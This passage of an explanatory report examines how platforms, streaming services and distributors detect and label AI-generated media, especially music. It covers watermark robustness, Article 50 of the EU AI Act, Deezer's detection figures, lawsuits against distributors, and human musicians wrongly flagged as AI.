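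Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 15 of the 17 files. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of those files, or 65%, so most of the failures involved files that did have a mark. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, and YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and from Grok, the AI model on X, although both companies use C2PA. The two files without a mark came from the company Luma. YouTube still labelled the Luma video, perhaps because it had introduced an internal detector in May that doesn't need a mark.

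The 61% is a rough figure, because the researchers used one prompt and posted everything from a single new account. The tests also leave two gaps that matter for music. They included no songs, so they don't show how often platforms label marked audio. Every upload was AI-generated, so the tests couldn't measure how often platforms wrongly label human-made work as AI-generated.

### Labels on deepfakes already in circulation

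Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms, most of them by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They examined a random sample of 500 by eye. Among the 400 from searches on political and other high-risk subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as realistic synthetic or manipulated content that could pass as genuine. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20% to 47%.

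Uploaders may have added some of those 14 labels themselves, since they had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. The platforms may therefore have detected an even smaller share on their own. Users can also overlook labels, because Instagram showed only 60% of its labels directly on the post and YouTube 82%, with the rest in a description.

The rate may be lower than in the upload test because people who spread deceptive videos have reason to choose tools that add no marks. They may also repost files that have already lost their marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test files again, the platforms had removed most of the original metadata and C2PA records. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read. Both companies use SynthID, so its watermark probably survived where the attached record didn't. A labelled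 video copied from one platform to another may thus arrive with no record and a watermark that the second platform can't read.

Evidence about false positives is rare, but this sample contains a few possible cases. Five of the 323 posts that the researchers did not classify as synthetic or manipulated carried an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that these five were fakes too convincing for them to recognise. If all five labels were wrong, the platforms or their users would have mislabelled about 1.5% of the 323 posts.

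### How watermarks survive compression and editing

Uploads to a music service go through more processing than a picture on Instagram does, but laboratory tests suggest that audio watermarks survive ordinary processing well. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares a new watermark, DeltaMark, with two existing ones. The table gives the share of watermarked recordings that each method still detected after processing. DeltaMark was not trained on the neural codecs in the last three rows.

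| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MP3 at 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC at 64 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A neural codec, higher quality | 99.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| The same codec, lower quality | 96.5% | 55.2% | 0% |
| A second neural codec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

An MP3 at 32 kbit/s sounds far worse than anything a music service would accept, so it is impressive for a watermark to survive that compression. Neural codecs do more damage because they discard whatever doesn't fit in their compact code, including inaudible watermarks. They can also make human recordings look synthetic. AudioSeal and WavMark produced no false positives in these tests. DeltaMark's false positive rate ranged from 0.2% to 1.0%, so part of its advantage may come from a looser threshold. At 1.0%, it would lead to as many false accusations against musicians as the classifier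 in the earlier examples.

*NeuMark* (2026) reports the same contrast between ordinary processing and neural codecs for a different set of watermarks. Speed changes were difficult for all of these watermarks, as they were for detectors that look for peaks at fixed frequencies. Developers can train a watermark to survive a particular codec, but the training protects against some other codecs more than others. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), training against either of two efficient codecs also helped with several others, but training against one of the two gave little protection from the other.

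Image watermark detection can also fail. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a watermarked picture, and warns that heavy compression or filtering can also defeat it. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that its watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may remove it.

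### Real photographs labelled "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram posts, and photographers soon found it on pictures they had taken with a camera. One of them, the former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected that the cropping tool in his Adobe software had triggered it. In July Meta explained that its systems read industry-standard marks, which some editing programs add even after minor retouching. It changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on those AI had generated.

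The marks on these photographs correctly showed that the software had used an AI feature. Meta's mistake was to treat retouched pictures like AI-generated ones. Better detection would not have prevented this, just as it would not prevent false ownership claims on Content ID. The drawback of Meta's remedy is that a serious alteration to a news photograph now gets the same inconspicuous notice as the removal of a speck of dust.

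Musicians could run into the same problem if audio software starts marking every recording processed with an AI noise filter or mastering tool. The metadata can prevent this only if platforms use the details about how AI was involved. IPTC's vocabulary already has separate terms for media generated entirely by AI and media that combine AI output with other material.

A wrong label based on a mark may also be harder to remove than one based on a classifier. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube lets creators delete labels applied by its internal detector, but not those based on more reliable signals. A filmmaker who had used AI to tidy one shot would be unable to delete the resulting label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal process for human-made work mislabelled as AI.

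### What Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable through a machine-readable mark. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The September upload test therefore took place before most existing generators had to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

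Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt people who act for purely personal, non-professional reasons, and artistic or satirical works have special disclosure rules. A record label that releases a song in a cloned voice would probably count as a deployer, but a fan who posts one for fun probably would not. Providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing, so many retouched photographs should be exempt.

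In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. The Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards on its own, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, so the code combines several. Providers who sign it agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and can add fingerprinting or logging, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories must also preserve existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when their systems transform someone else's file, and must forbid users from deliberately removing such marks (IPTC, 2026).

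By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice company Resemble AI. The music generators Suno and Udio and the voice generator ElevenLabs had not signed. These three companies still have to obey the Act, but must justify their own methods to the authorities.

Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies, including Suno and ElevenLabs (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven companies appeared to have none. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator. Older systems were still in a four-month grace period in the EU, but a similar law in California already applied.

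Article 50 does not require platforms to detect AI-generated media in their users' uploads. The Commission's guidelines state that a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a deployer nor liable under the Act. They "strongly encourage" such a platform to preserve marks but do not require it to. A company such as Google has duties as the maker of a generator, but hosting videos on YouTube gives it no further duties under Article 50.

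The Digital Services Act comes closer to such a duty. It requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Commission guidance on elections recommends these labels, but platforms may choose other measures. As Rijsbosch and colleagues observe, neither the Act nor its published guidance specifies which detection methods platforms should use or how they should handle mislabelled work.

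## Detection in use at music services and YouTube

Several music services try to detect AI-generated uploads, mainly to protect the royalties they pay to musicians, although the EU's AI Act doesn't require them to. Outsiders can check little of what these companies report. Deezer has published error rates for its detector but not the tests behind them, and YouTube announced its latest measures without giving any error rates.

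### Deezer's count of AI-generated tracks

Deezer has run its detector since January 2025 and announces every few months how many fully AI-generated tracks it receives. The first two counts in the table below come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* and TechCentral.ie's *Deezer says more than 18% of new content is AI-generated* (2025). The September figures come from Deezer (2025) and the November figures from Deezer (2025). The 2026 counts come from Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated* (2026) and Deezer (2026). Dividing each count by its share of uploads gives total uploads, and subtracting the flagged tracks from that total gives the last column.

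| Month | Flagged tracks a day | Share of uploads | Unflagged tracks a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% on peak days | 90,000 |

The number of flagged tracks rose ninefold in 17 months, while the number of unflagged tracks hardly changed. The last column is approximate because Deezer rounds its figures, but nearly all the growth in uploads evidently came from tracks that the detector flagged. If the detector had been missing more and more AI-generated tracks, the number of unflagged tracks should have grown too, unless people were uploading less music of their own.

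Deezer tagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025. It excluded more than 42 million from recommendations in the year to November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article on musicians suspected of using AI. That is an average of 115,000 a day, well above the June count. Either uploads have kept rising quickly or the total includes tracks already in the catalogue.

Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, partly because the company keeps flagged tracks out of its recommendations and edited playlists. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Fraud typically means that somebody used software or fake accounts to play the tracks and collect royalties.

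An AI detector can therefore find only part of the fraud. If flagged tracks received 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, the fraudulent ones would make up 2.55% of all streams, about a third of the 8%. The other two thirds would involve tracks that Deezer hadn't flagged as AI-generated. The 3% and 85% are the upper ends of their ranges, so the true proportion of fraud outside the flagged tracks is probably larger.

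### Deezer's stated error rates

Deezer says its detector is 99.8% accurate. It estimates that the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones, a rate it also advertises on its sales page, *Detect AI music*. At Deezer's volume, that rate means at most nine false flags a day, or about 3,300 a year.

The 99.8% seems to be the detection rate with a different label, since at those error rates, a test with equal numbers of human and synthetic tracks would give an accuracy of 99.9%. Afchar and colleagues also reported 99.8% in their laboratory study of rebuilt recordings, but Deezer doesn't link the two figures.

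Deezer doesn't identify the tracks it used to measure these rates or name an outside auditor. To support a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would need to test about 30,000 independent human-made tracks with no false flags. A streaming service with a large back catalogue could easily assemble that many, so the claim is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing how varied the test music was.

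Some of Deezer's customers may have tested the detector themselves. In January 2026 the company licensed it to Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, according to PPC Land's *Deezer's free AI music detector now works across 20 streaming platforms*. Deezer reports "successful tests" with Sacem but gives no results. Billboard also uses the tool to identify AI-generated songs on its charts.

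The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check. In it, a copy of one component of the tool wrongly flagged 5.6% of pre-2010 uploads. That is 560 times the maximum Deezer advertises, but Deezer's figure is for the complete tool, so the result doesn't refute it.

In June 2026 Deezer released a free tool that checks playlists on other streaming services for AI-generated music. If it uses the same detector as Deezer's own service, anyone could test that detector by checking playlists of recordings made before music generators existed and counting how many it wrongly flags.

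Even a tiny error rate adds up when the checker scans a whole music collection. If the false positive rate were exactly 0.01% and errors were independent, 9.5% of people with 1,000 human-made tracks would see at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Deezer told Music Business Worldwide that nearly half of the users who join from another service have AI-generated tracks in their playlists (*Deezer now lets listeners scan their own playlists for AI slop*). False flags could account for some of that figure, though probably not most of it.

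Deezer applies its AI tag to whole albums, which it says further reduces errors. Whether it does depends on how many tracks must be flagged before an album is tagged. If one flagged track were enough to tag a ten-track album, a false positive rate of 0.01% per track would become nearly 0.1% per album. If most of the tracks had to be flagged, isolated errors would almost never lead to a tag. But albums by a musician whose production style triggers the detector on every track would still be wrongly tagged, and a few AI-generated songs on a mostly human album could go untagged.

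### Why a count of flagged tracks cannot reveal misses

Deezer's daily count is roughly the number of AI-generated uploads multiplied by the detection rate, and the company observes only the count. A count of 90,000 could mean that the detector catches nearly everything or that it misses a large part of a bigger total. The next table shows these possibilities, assuming 180,000 uploads a day and no false flags.

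| Detection rate | AI-generated uploads | Missed | True share of uploads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.8% | 90,180 | 180 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 55.6% |
| 75% | 120,000 | 30,000 | 66.7% |
| 60% | 150,000 | 60,000 | 83.3% |

All four cases produce the same announcement. The count rules out only a detection rate below 50%, which would require more AI-generated tracks than uploads. Griffin (2025), in *Huge number of AI-generated songs on streaming services exposed by Deezer*, likewise noted of the first count that the true share might be higher than 10%.

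Some of the growth in Deezer's count since January 2025 may come from improvements to its detector. Deezer can add almost any generator to the detector once it has examples of the output, and each addition raises the count even if uploads stay the same.

A service can estimate how many AI-generated tracks its detector misses by running a second detector on the same uploads, much as biologists estimate an animal population by trapping it twice. Suppose the first detector flags 9,000 tracks and the second flags 8,000, with 7,500 tracks flagged by both. The first detector caught 7,500 of the 8,000 tracks the second flagged, or 93.75%. If it catches the same share of all AI-generated tracks, the uploads contain 9,600 of them (9,000 ÷ 0.9375), and it missed 600.

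The method assumes that neither detector wrongly flags a track and that their misses are independent. Two detectors trained on the same generators will tend to miss tracks from the same unfamiliar generators, so the estimate would be too low. The public would still learn more from it than from a single count, and distributors and streaming services already scan many of the same tracks.

### Screening by distributors and streaming services

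Most independent musicians reach streaming services through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to all the services at once. A distributor that detects an AI-generated song can therefore keep it off every service before release.

In April 2026 the French company Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, announced that it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed generators. 凤凰网 reports that Believe may refuse a release even if AI contributed only part of it. A recording does not show whether its generator was licensed, so the detector has to identify which generator produced the sound. Deezer's tool can also identify the generator, but this is harder than separating human from synthetic music, and a song with one AI-generated part gives the software less synthetic audio to analyse.

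DistroKid, the largest distributor by volume, also runs an AI detector but is resisting pressure to publish its results. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Universal Music Group and Sony Music asked a New York court to make DistroKid disclose how many tracks the detector analyses and flags each month. The labels want the numbers for their case against the music generator Suno. DistroKid, which isn't a party to that case, says it will cooperate with the legal process. Court filings show it delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one streaming service in six months, or about 66,000 a day.

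Boles (2026), in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*, reports that 75.8% of a sample of 1,551 AI-generated tracks from early 2026 had come through DistroKid. The sample came from submissions to music charts, and that share can't hold for uploads in general. If it did, and half of all new music were AI-generated, DistroKid's AI-generated tracks would make up 38% of all new music. DistroKid is thought to deliver 30–40% of new music in total, so almost none of its tracks could be by human musicians.

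The main rules differ in how a company decides that a track is AI-generated.

| Company | Rule | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels fully AI-generated music | June 2025 | Detection |
| Believe and TuneCore | Block music from unlicensed generators | April 2026 | Detection |
| Deezer | Removes some flagged tracks | July 2026 | Detection |
| Spotify | Labels "AI personas" and doesn't recommend them | October 2026 | The artist's public identity |
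| Apple Music | Displays AI tags | In use by December 2026 | Disclosure by labels and distributors |
| YouTube | Excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts | December 2026 | Not specified in the announcement |
| Tidal | Bans fully AI-generated music | 9 December 2026 | Detection |

A disclosure rule poses little risk to honest musicians because it doesn't rely on a classifier to judge their music. But it misses the people who have most to gain from hiding their use of AI. Detection can catch them, though it also flags some music wrongly. Apple Music partly combines the two. When it learns of unlabelled tracks, it asks the label or distributor to check them with its own detection models and update the tags.

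Bandcamp's ban covers some hybrid works. Detectors judge these works unreliably, so detection alone would be a poor basis for such a rule. The Chinese company Tencent Music avoids deciding how much AI is too much. 凤凰网 reports that Tencent Music's software gives songs a label saying they contain features of AI-generated content, which describes the sound rather than who made the song.

Spotify also has rules that apply whether or not a track is AI-generated. A track earns no royalties until it reaches 1,000 streams, a rule that Flynn notes the company has presented as a defence against AI-generated music. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it had removed about 75 million "spammy tracks" in 12 months. Spam also includes human-made songs uploaded hundreds of times, so the total is not a count of AI music, although D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes all the removed tracks as AI-generated.

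Deezer's July 2026 rule makes a false flag more serious. The company now removes flagged tracks that have been used for fraud or that nobody has streamed for six months. Because Deezer doesn't recommend flagged tracks, a false flag could leave an unknown musician's track without listeners and lead to its removal.

### YouTube's likeness claims and payout rule

YouTube's likeness detection began with faces and is now open to all users over 18. If an enrolled person finds an imitation and complains, YouTube can attach a likeness claim to the video and block it completely. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that the claim carries no strike against the uploader's account. Unlike Content ID, a likeness claim doesn't let the person share the video's advertising revenue, so they can only have the video taken down or leave it up.

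In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a likeness claim:

- The person gave documented permission.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- The recording is authentic, with no AI or other alteration.
- The person named in the claim doesn't appear in the video.

These categories separate errors that Content ID's dispute figures mix together. If an uploader proves that the person doesn't appear in the video, the match was false. Proof that the recording is authentic shows that someone mistook real footage for synthetic. Disputes over permission or parody are about the right to use a likeness, which the software may have identified correctly. If YouTube published the number of disputes and their outcomes in each category, outsiders could estimate how often each kind of error occurs among disputed claims. Rijo found no figures on how many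 disputes succeed, no time limit for reviews and no commitment to have a person review every case.

On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a similar search for singing voices. Diab says the software scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice, and the artist or a representative then decides whether to request removal. He gives no figures for how often it misses an imitation or matches the wrong singer.

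The software has to determine whose voice a recording resembles and whether AI produced it. It could misidentify a human soundalike as the artist, or label a heavily processed recording of the real singer as AI-generated. Accidental matches also become more common as more artists join. If YouTube compared each upload with 10,000 enrolled voices and each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 1% of uploads would match somebody by accident. Artists can discard most of these by listening to the matches, but those with thousands of matches may delegate the work or stop checking carefully.

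The new rule that excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts has no such step. Diab told Flynn that using a generator to assist with a song shouldn't stop a musician from earning revenue or appearing in recommendations. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects the rule to raise questions about where YouTube draws the line between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated songs. Musicians who make hybrid songs can't judge their risk of losing income without knowing how YouTube classifies those songs and how often it gets them wrong.

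### Popular AI songs without a label

On 7 December 2026 the Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which the newspaper did not name. The study found AI-generated songs with millions of plays and no AI label. Music by two well-known AI acts, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, appeared without AI labels on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube (Lee, 2026, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*).

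Houghton (2026) explains in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that the same release could have a label on one service and none on another. Some of these differences result from the services' rules rather than errors by their software. Spotify, for example, labels an AI persona only if listeners might mistake it for a human. This rule doesn't explain every missing label on Spotify, because some acts that presented themselves as human still had none when the Guardian published its article. YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper had pointed out, which suggests it agreed they should have had labels.

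The study rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling. Deezer responded that synthetic tracks can escape detection if uploaders alter them to remove traces of AI, and that a future update would probably catch the tracks it had missed. Laboratory tests support the first claim, since changes in pitch and speed made a copy of Deezer's published method miss most synthetic tracks.

Deezer's stated miss rate of 0.2% is consistent with a few AI-generated songs going unlabelled. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 27,000 tracks in 2025 while tagging 13.4 million. But if Deezer measured the rate on unaltered tracks, the detector could miss a far higher share of tracks from uploaders who are trying to avoid detection.

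Missed tracks can also reach a disproportionately large audience. Deezer excludes flagged tracks from recommendations but treats missed ones like any other music, so they can collect millions of plays. A service could miss only a very small fraction of AI-generated tracks and still fail to label a substantial share of the AI-generated music people hear. Deezer's estimate that AI-generated music receives 1–3% of streams excludes these plays, because Deezer can count only the tracks it has detected.

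The leaked study can't be used to estimate a miss rate either, because it highlights popular acts, which are not a random sample of AI-generated music. Record companies also have a financial interest in stricter labelling. Still, the study shows that all five services failed to label music by acts already widely known to be AI, which they could have found without a detector.

### What pushes thresholds up or down

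Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams, so every fraudulent stream reduces what other musicians earn. This gives services and record companies a reason to favour a looser threshold, which flags more tracks. Deezer's finding that up to 85% of streams on AI-generated tracks are fraudulent strengthens the case for a looser threshold. But a few accounts could be responsible for most of those streams, so most uploaders of AI-generated music may not be committing fraud.

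Lawsuits add to the pressure on distributors. Universal sued DistroKid in a Delaware federal court on 15 September 2026, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline" (Law360, *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*). Universal accuses DistroKid of tolerating mass uploads of AI-generated music while presenting itself as an opponent of fraud (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). The complaint also lists 1,000 recordings that DistroKid allegedly infringed, including through sped-up and slowed-down copies. Universal says it does not object to music clearly labelled as AI.

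On 4 December, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It calls the claim that its filtering is inadequate "flat-out wrong" and argues that Universal has identified only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing a problematic track. It also points out that it charges musicians a flat fee, so it doesn't earn more when they upload more. Boles reports that Universal's reply is due on 15 January 2027.

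Universal and two other music companies had already sued Believe and TuneCore for at least $500 million in November 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Believe and TuneCore for $500 million, alleging ‘industrial-scale copyright infringement’*. The parties settled in April 2026, the same month Believe announced its stricter AI rules. The terms are secret, so the timing may be a coincidence.

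US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These sums apply to copyright infringement, not to AI-generated music as such, but they show why a cautious distributor might remove tracks on weak evidence. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the distributor $25 in lost fees, and one infringing track in ten leads to the minimum damages of $750, an average of $75 per track. If *x* is the probability that a track infringes, removing it is cheaper for the distributor whenever:

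75*x* > 25(1 − *x*)

That is true whenever *x* is above 25%. A track that is 70% likely to be legitimate would therefore be removed. The calculation leaves out the musician's lost income, which the distributor doesn't bear.

But services also face complaints about wrongful removals. In the weeks after Universal's suit, independent musicians reported that DistroKid had taken down original recordings, licensed covers and public-domain recordings. Houghton (2026) infers in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that the company had tightened its automated enforcement. DistroKid instead attributes the removals to claims by Universal and says they affected "a very small number of recordings". Many of the notices named Universal as the complainant, so these cases are better evidence about copyright claims than about errors in AI detection.

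Musicians have less leverage over DistroKid than Universal does. A dissatisfied musician can switch distributors, but DistroKid loses only a small fee, and other distributors screen uploads too. TuneCore has also held back releases by musicians who said they hadn't used generative AI. Diab told Flynn that YouTube prefers not to remove whole categories of content, because some of it may find an audience. A song that YouTube wrongly classifies therefore at least stays available.

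## Who bears the errors, and what appeals correct

In 2026 several musicians publicly complained that a distributor had mistaken their recordings for AI-generated music. One band had its release back on schedule within days. A veteran singer gave up waiting and dropped a song from his album so that the rest could come out. A musician who contests an AI flag usually depends on the company that raised it, without the fixed deadlines that apply when an uploader disputes a copyright claim on YouTube.

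### Zao and Papa Michigan

Zao, an American metalcore band, had used TuneCore for more than ten years when the distributor flagged its new EP, *Pillars*, in April 2026. Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026) reprints the band's response. To argue that it hadn't used AI, Zao posted a picture of the session in its recording software and pointed out that it hadn't corrected the drummer's timing or muted the breaths between vocal lines. One track showed a warning that the recording level was too high.

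Zao couldn't reach anyone at TuneCore who would explain the flag, and considered releasing the music only on vinyl. After the complaint spread, the band reported that TuneCore had suddenly "fixed" the problem and that the release was again scheduled for 26 June. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI as Music Enters a New Age* (2026) covered both the complaint and the correction on 29 April, so the public dispute lasted a few days at most. Neither magazine reports an explanation from TuneCore.

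The Jamaican dancehall singer Papa Michigan had less success. TuneCore refused to distribute his album *So Many Roads* because of its seventh track, "Who Can Be Against Me". The Jamaica Gleaner's *'AI false positive becoming more common in music'* (2026) quotes the company's letter, in which reviewers reported signs of AI tools trained on improperly licensed data. In response, Michigan showed the studio and the musicians who had played on the track on social media. He also filed a formal appeal, saying that the song was recorded entirely by humans and asking for a human moderator.

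Michigan then removed the song and released the rest of the album on 14 August. According to 凤凰网, he dropped the song to stop the whole album being held up in review. The Gleaner's article appeared more than seven weeks after that release and mentions no answer to his appeal. When a distributor refuses a complete release over one track, each false flag does much more harm, and the artist has a strong reason to abandon the song instead of defending it.

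TuneCore's reversal suggests it was wrong about Zao, though it may just have wanted to avoid a public argument. Michigan's case is unresolved, since he and the company disagree and no outsider has examined the recording. Even an honest artist can't always rule out AI traces, because they could come from a bought sample or a mixing engineer's software.

Wieduwilt's *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* describes a similar case at another distributor, Ditto Music. The singer JKLN had written, produced, recorded and mixed "I Need U" herself, but Ditto flagged the song as AI-generated and pulled it from Apple Music, iTunes, TikTok and other services, though it stayed on Spotify. One distributor's decision can remove a song from several services that never judged it.

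### The removals at DistroKid

DistroKid attributes its song removals in the autumn to copyright claims by Universal. There is no evidence that an AI detector misjudged these songs, according to 中央社's *真人寫的歌也被下架* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of The Verge's reporting. Some commentators saw the removals as another case of AI-detection error. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, blamed software that can't tell which musicians are human.

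The singer-songwriter Josh Sahunta learned from a friend that his 2022 album *Mellowdrama* had disappeared from Spotify, according to ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026). Within days it was also gone from Apple Music and YouTube. DistroKid had frozen his royalties too. After leaving several emails unanswered, DistroKid's support staff told him the reason was copyright infringement, but didn't name the claimant or the recordings he had supposedly copied. He had written and recorded the album himself, but couldn't disprove an accusation that gave no details. By the time ROMBO published its report on 13 October, he had gone public on Instagram. The report doesn't mention the album being restored.

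Another musician, McGwire, lost six songs. One was a cover he says he had licensed, and another used a backing track he had bought. DistroKid removed a third over an uncleared sample, although the song he had allegedly sampled came out two years after his own. If McGwire's dates are right, somebody mistook the earlier recording for the copy, and a quick check of the release dates would have caught the error. The same mix-up may have happened to Samantha Shokin's folk song.

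McGwire and others say they heard nothing from DistroKid until they contacted it, and Houghton reports that many of the notices gave them no way to dispute the removal. DistroKid expressed regret to the affected artists and said it was working to limit the disruption. Music Business Worldwide's *DistroKid faces potential class-action lawsuit over how it handles takedown requests* describes a similar earlier complaint, in which a small label alleged that DistroKid wouldn't tell it which services had received requests to remove its music. DistroKid allegedly told the label to settle the matter with the person behind the requests, and kept withholding the information even after learning that this person had cut off contact.

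### Whether detectors flag some genres more often

*False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) says that electronic music receives the most false flags, and also mentions darkwave and post-punk. Synthesisers, drum machines and processed vocals could plausibly cause these errors. But Boisvert relays a report by Digital Music News and gives no error rates for any genre.

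Much of the evidence may come from a single test. In June 2026 the German musician André Grafert released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic group Twice a Man under the name Coloured Tears. He says he used no generative AI. The promotion agency International Artist Marketing ran the covers through the online detector SubmitHub, which flagged all 23 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to 凤凰网. Spot checks with other tools, including TrackVerifier and ACRCloud, gave similar results. Boisvert names the same tools.

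The agency then tested Twice a Man's original recordings from 1982 to 1986, which are certainly human-made. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when it analysed them through YouTube links, but classified the same seven as human when it used Spotify. SubmitHub replied that low-quality audio from YouTube can cause mistakes, and that its score doesn't measure how much of a song is AI-generated.

These seven songs are much better evidence of false positives than an artist's denial, because no music generator existed when the group recorded them. But they are weak evidence that genre caused the errors. The detector classified the Spotify versions of the same songs correctly, so the difference came from the file. To separate the effects of genre and file, someone would have to take folk, metal and electronic recordings of known human origin from the same source and run them through the same detector.

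The TuneCore cases don't fit the genre theory well either. Evon Mullings, who manages the Jamaica Music Society, told the Gleaner that perfectly regular drums and heavy Auto-Tune can trigger a detector, but Zao's drums were irregular and Michigan's musicians had played live. Uneven timing may persuade a human reviewer, but it doesn't remove the traces in the audio spectrum that the detectors researchers have examined largely rely on.

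### What case reports can establish

Case reports show that companies flag music whose makers insist it is human-made, and they describe what happens to the artists afterwards. They can't establish a false positive rate, because nobody knows how many human-made tracks the distributors screened or how many wrongly flagged musicians kept quiet. Five published cases could represent 50 false flags if one in ten reached the press, or 5,000 if one in a thousand did.

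Mullings says false positives are becoming more common. This is likely even if detectors haven't got worse, because more companies now screen music and the same error rate produces more mistakes. But publicity also attracts doubtful cases. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp’s ‘No AI’ ban, the first artists report deleted and lost* collects complaints about Bandcamp from social media and review sites. One complainant had used AI vocal tools, and in another case there was no proof that Bandcamp had removed the album.

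Measuring how often a detector wrongly flags human work requires a sample of known origin. In one experiment from *The AI music arms race*, according to 凤凰网, the commercial detector Ircam Amplify wrongly flagged 7 of 150 human tracks, or 4.7%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, but even that range is a better guide to how often such errors occur than any number of complaints.

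### How a Content ID dispute proceeds

A claimant who doesn't answer a Content ID dispute in time loses the claim. The uploader can take an objection through three stages:

| Uploader's step | Claimant's deadline | If the claimant does nothing |
|---|---:|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | The claim lapses |
| Appeal | 7 days | The claim lapses |
| Counter-notification after a removal | 10 business days to show court action | The video returns |

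If the claimant uses all the time allowed and the uploader responds immediately at each stage, the process takes about 51 days. An uploader whose video is blocked can sometimes go straight to an appeal, which shortens the process to about three weeks. These totals exclude the time YouTube takes to examine counter-notifications, most of which it rejects.

YouTube's dispute process protects an uploader's revenue better than their publishing schedule. While a dispute over a monetised video is open, YouTube keeps collecting the advertising revenue and holds it for whichever side wins. If the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds the revenue from the first day of the claim. If they dispute later, it holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute. A blocked video earns nothing, so there is no revenue to hold. Any active claim blocks a short vertical video,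 so a claimant who takes 30 days to respond to a dispute can keep the video offline for that time without giving a reason.

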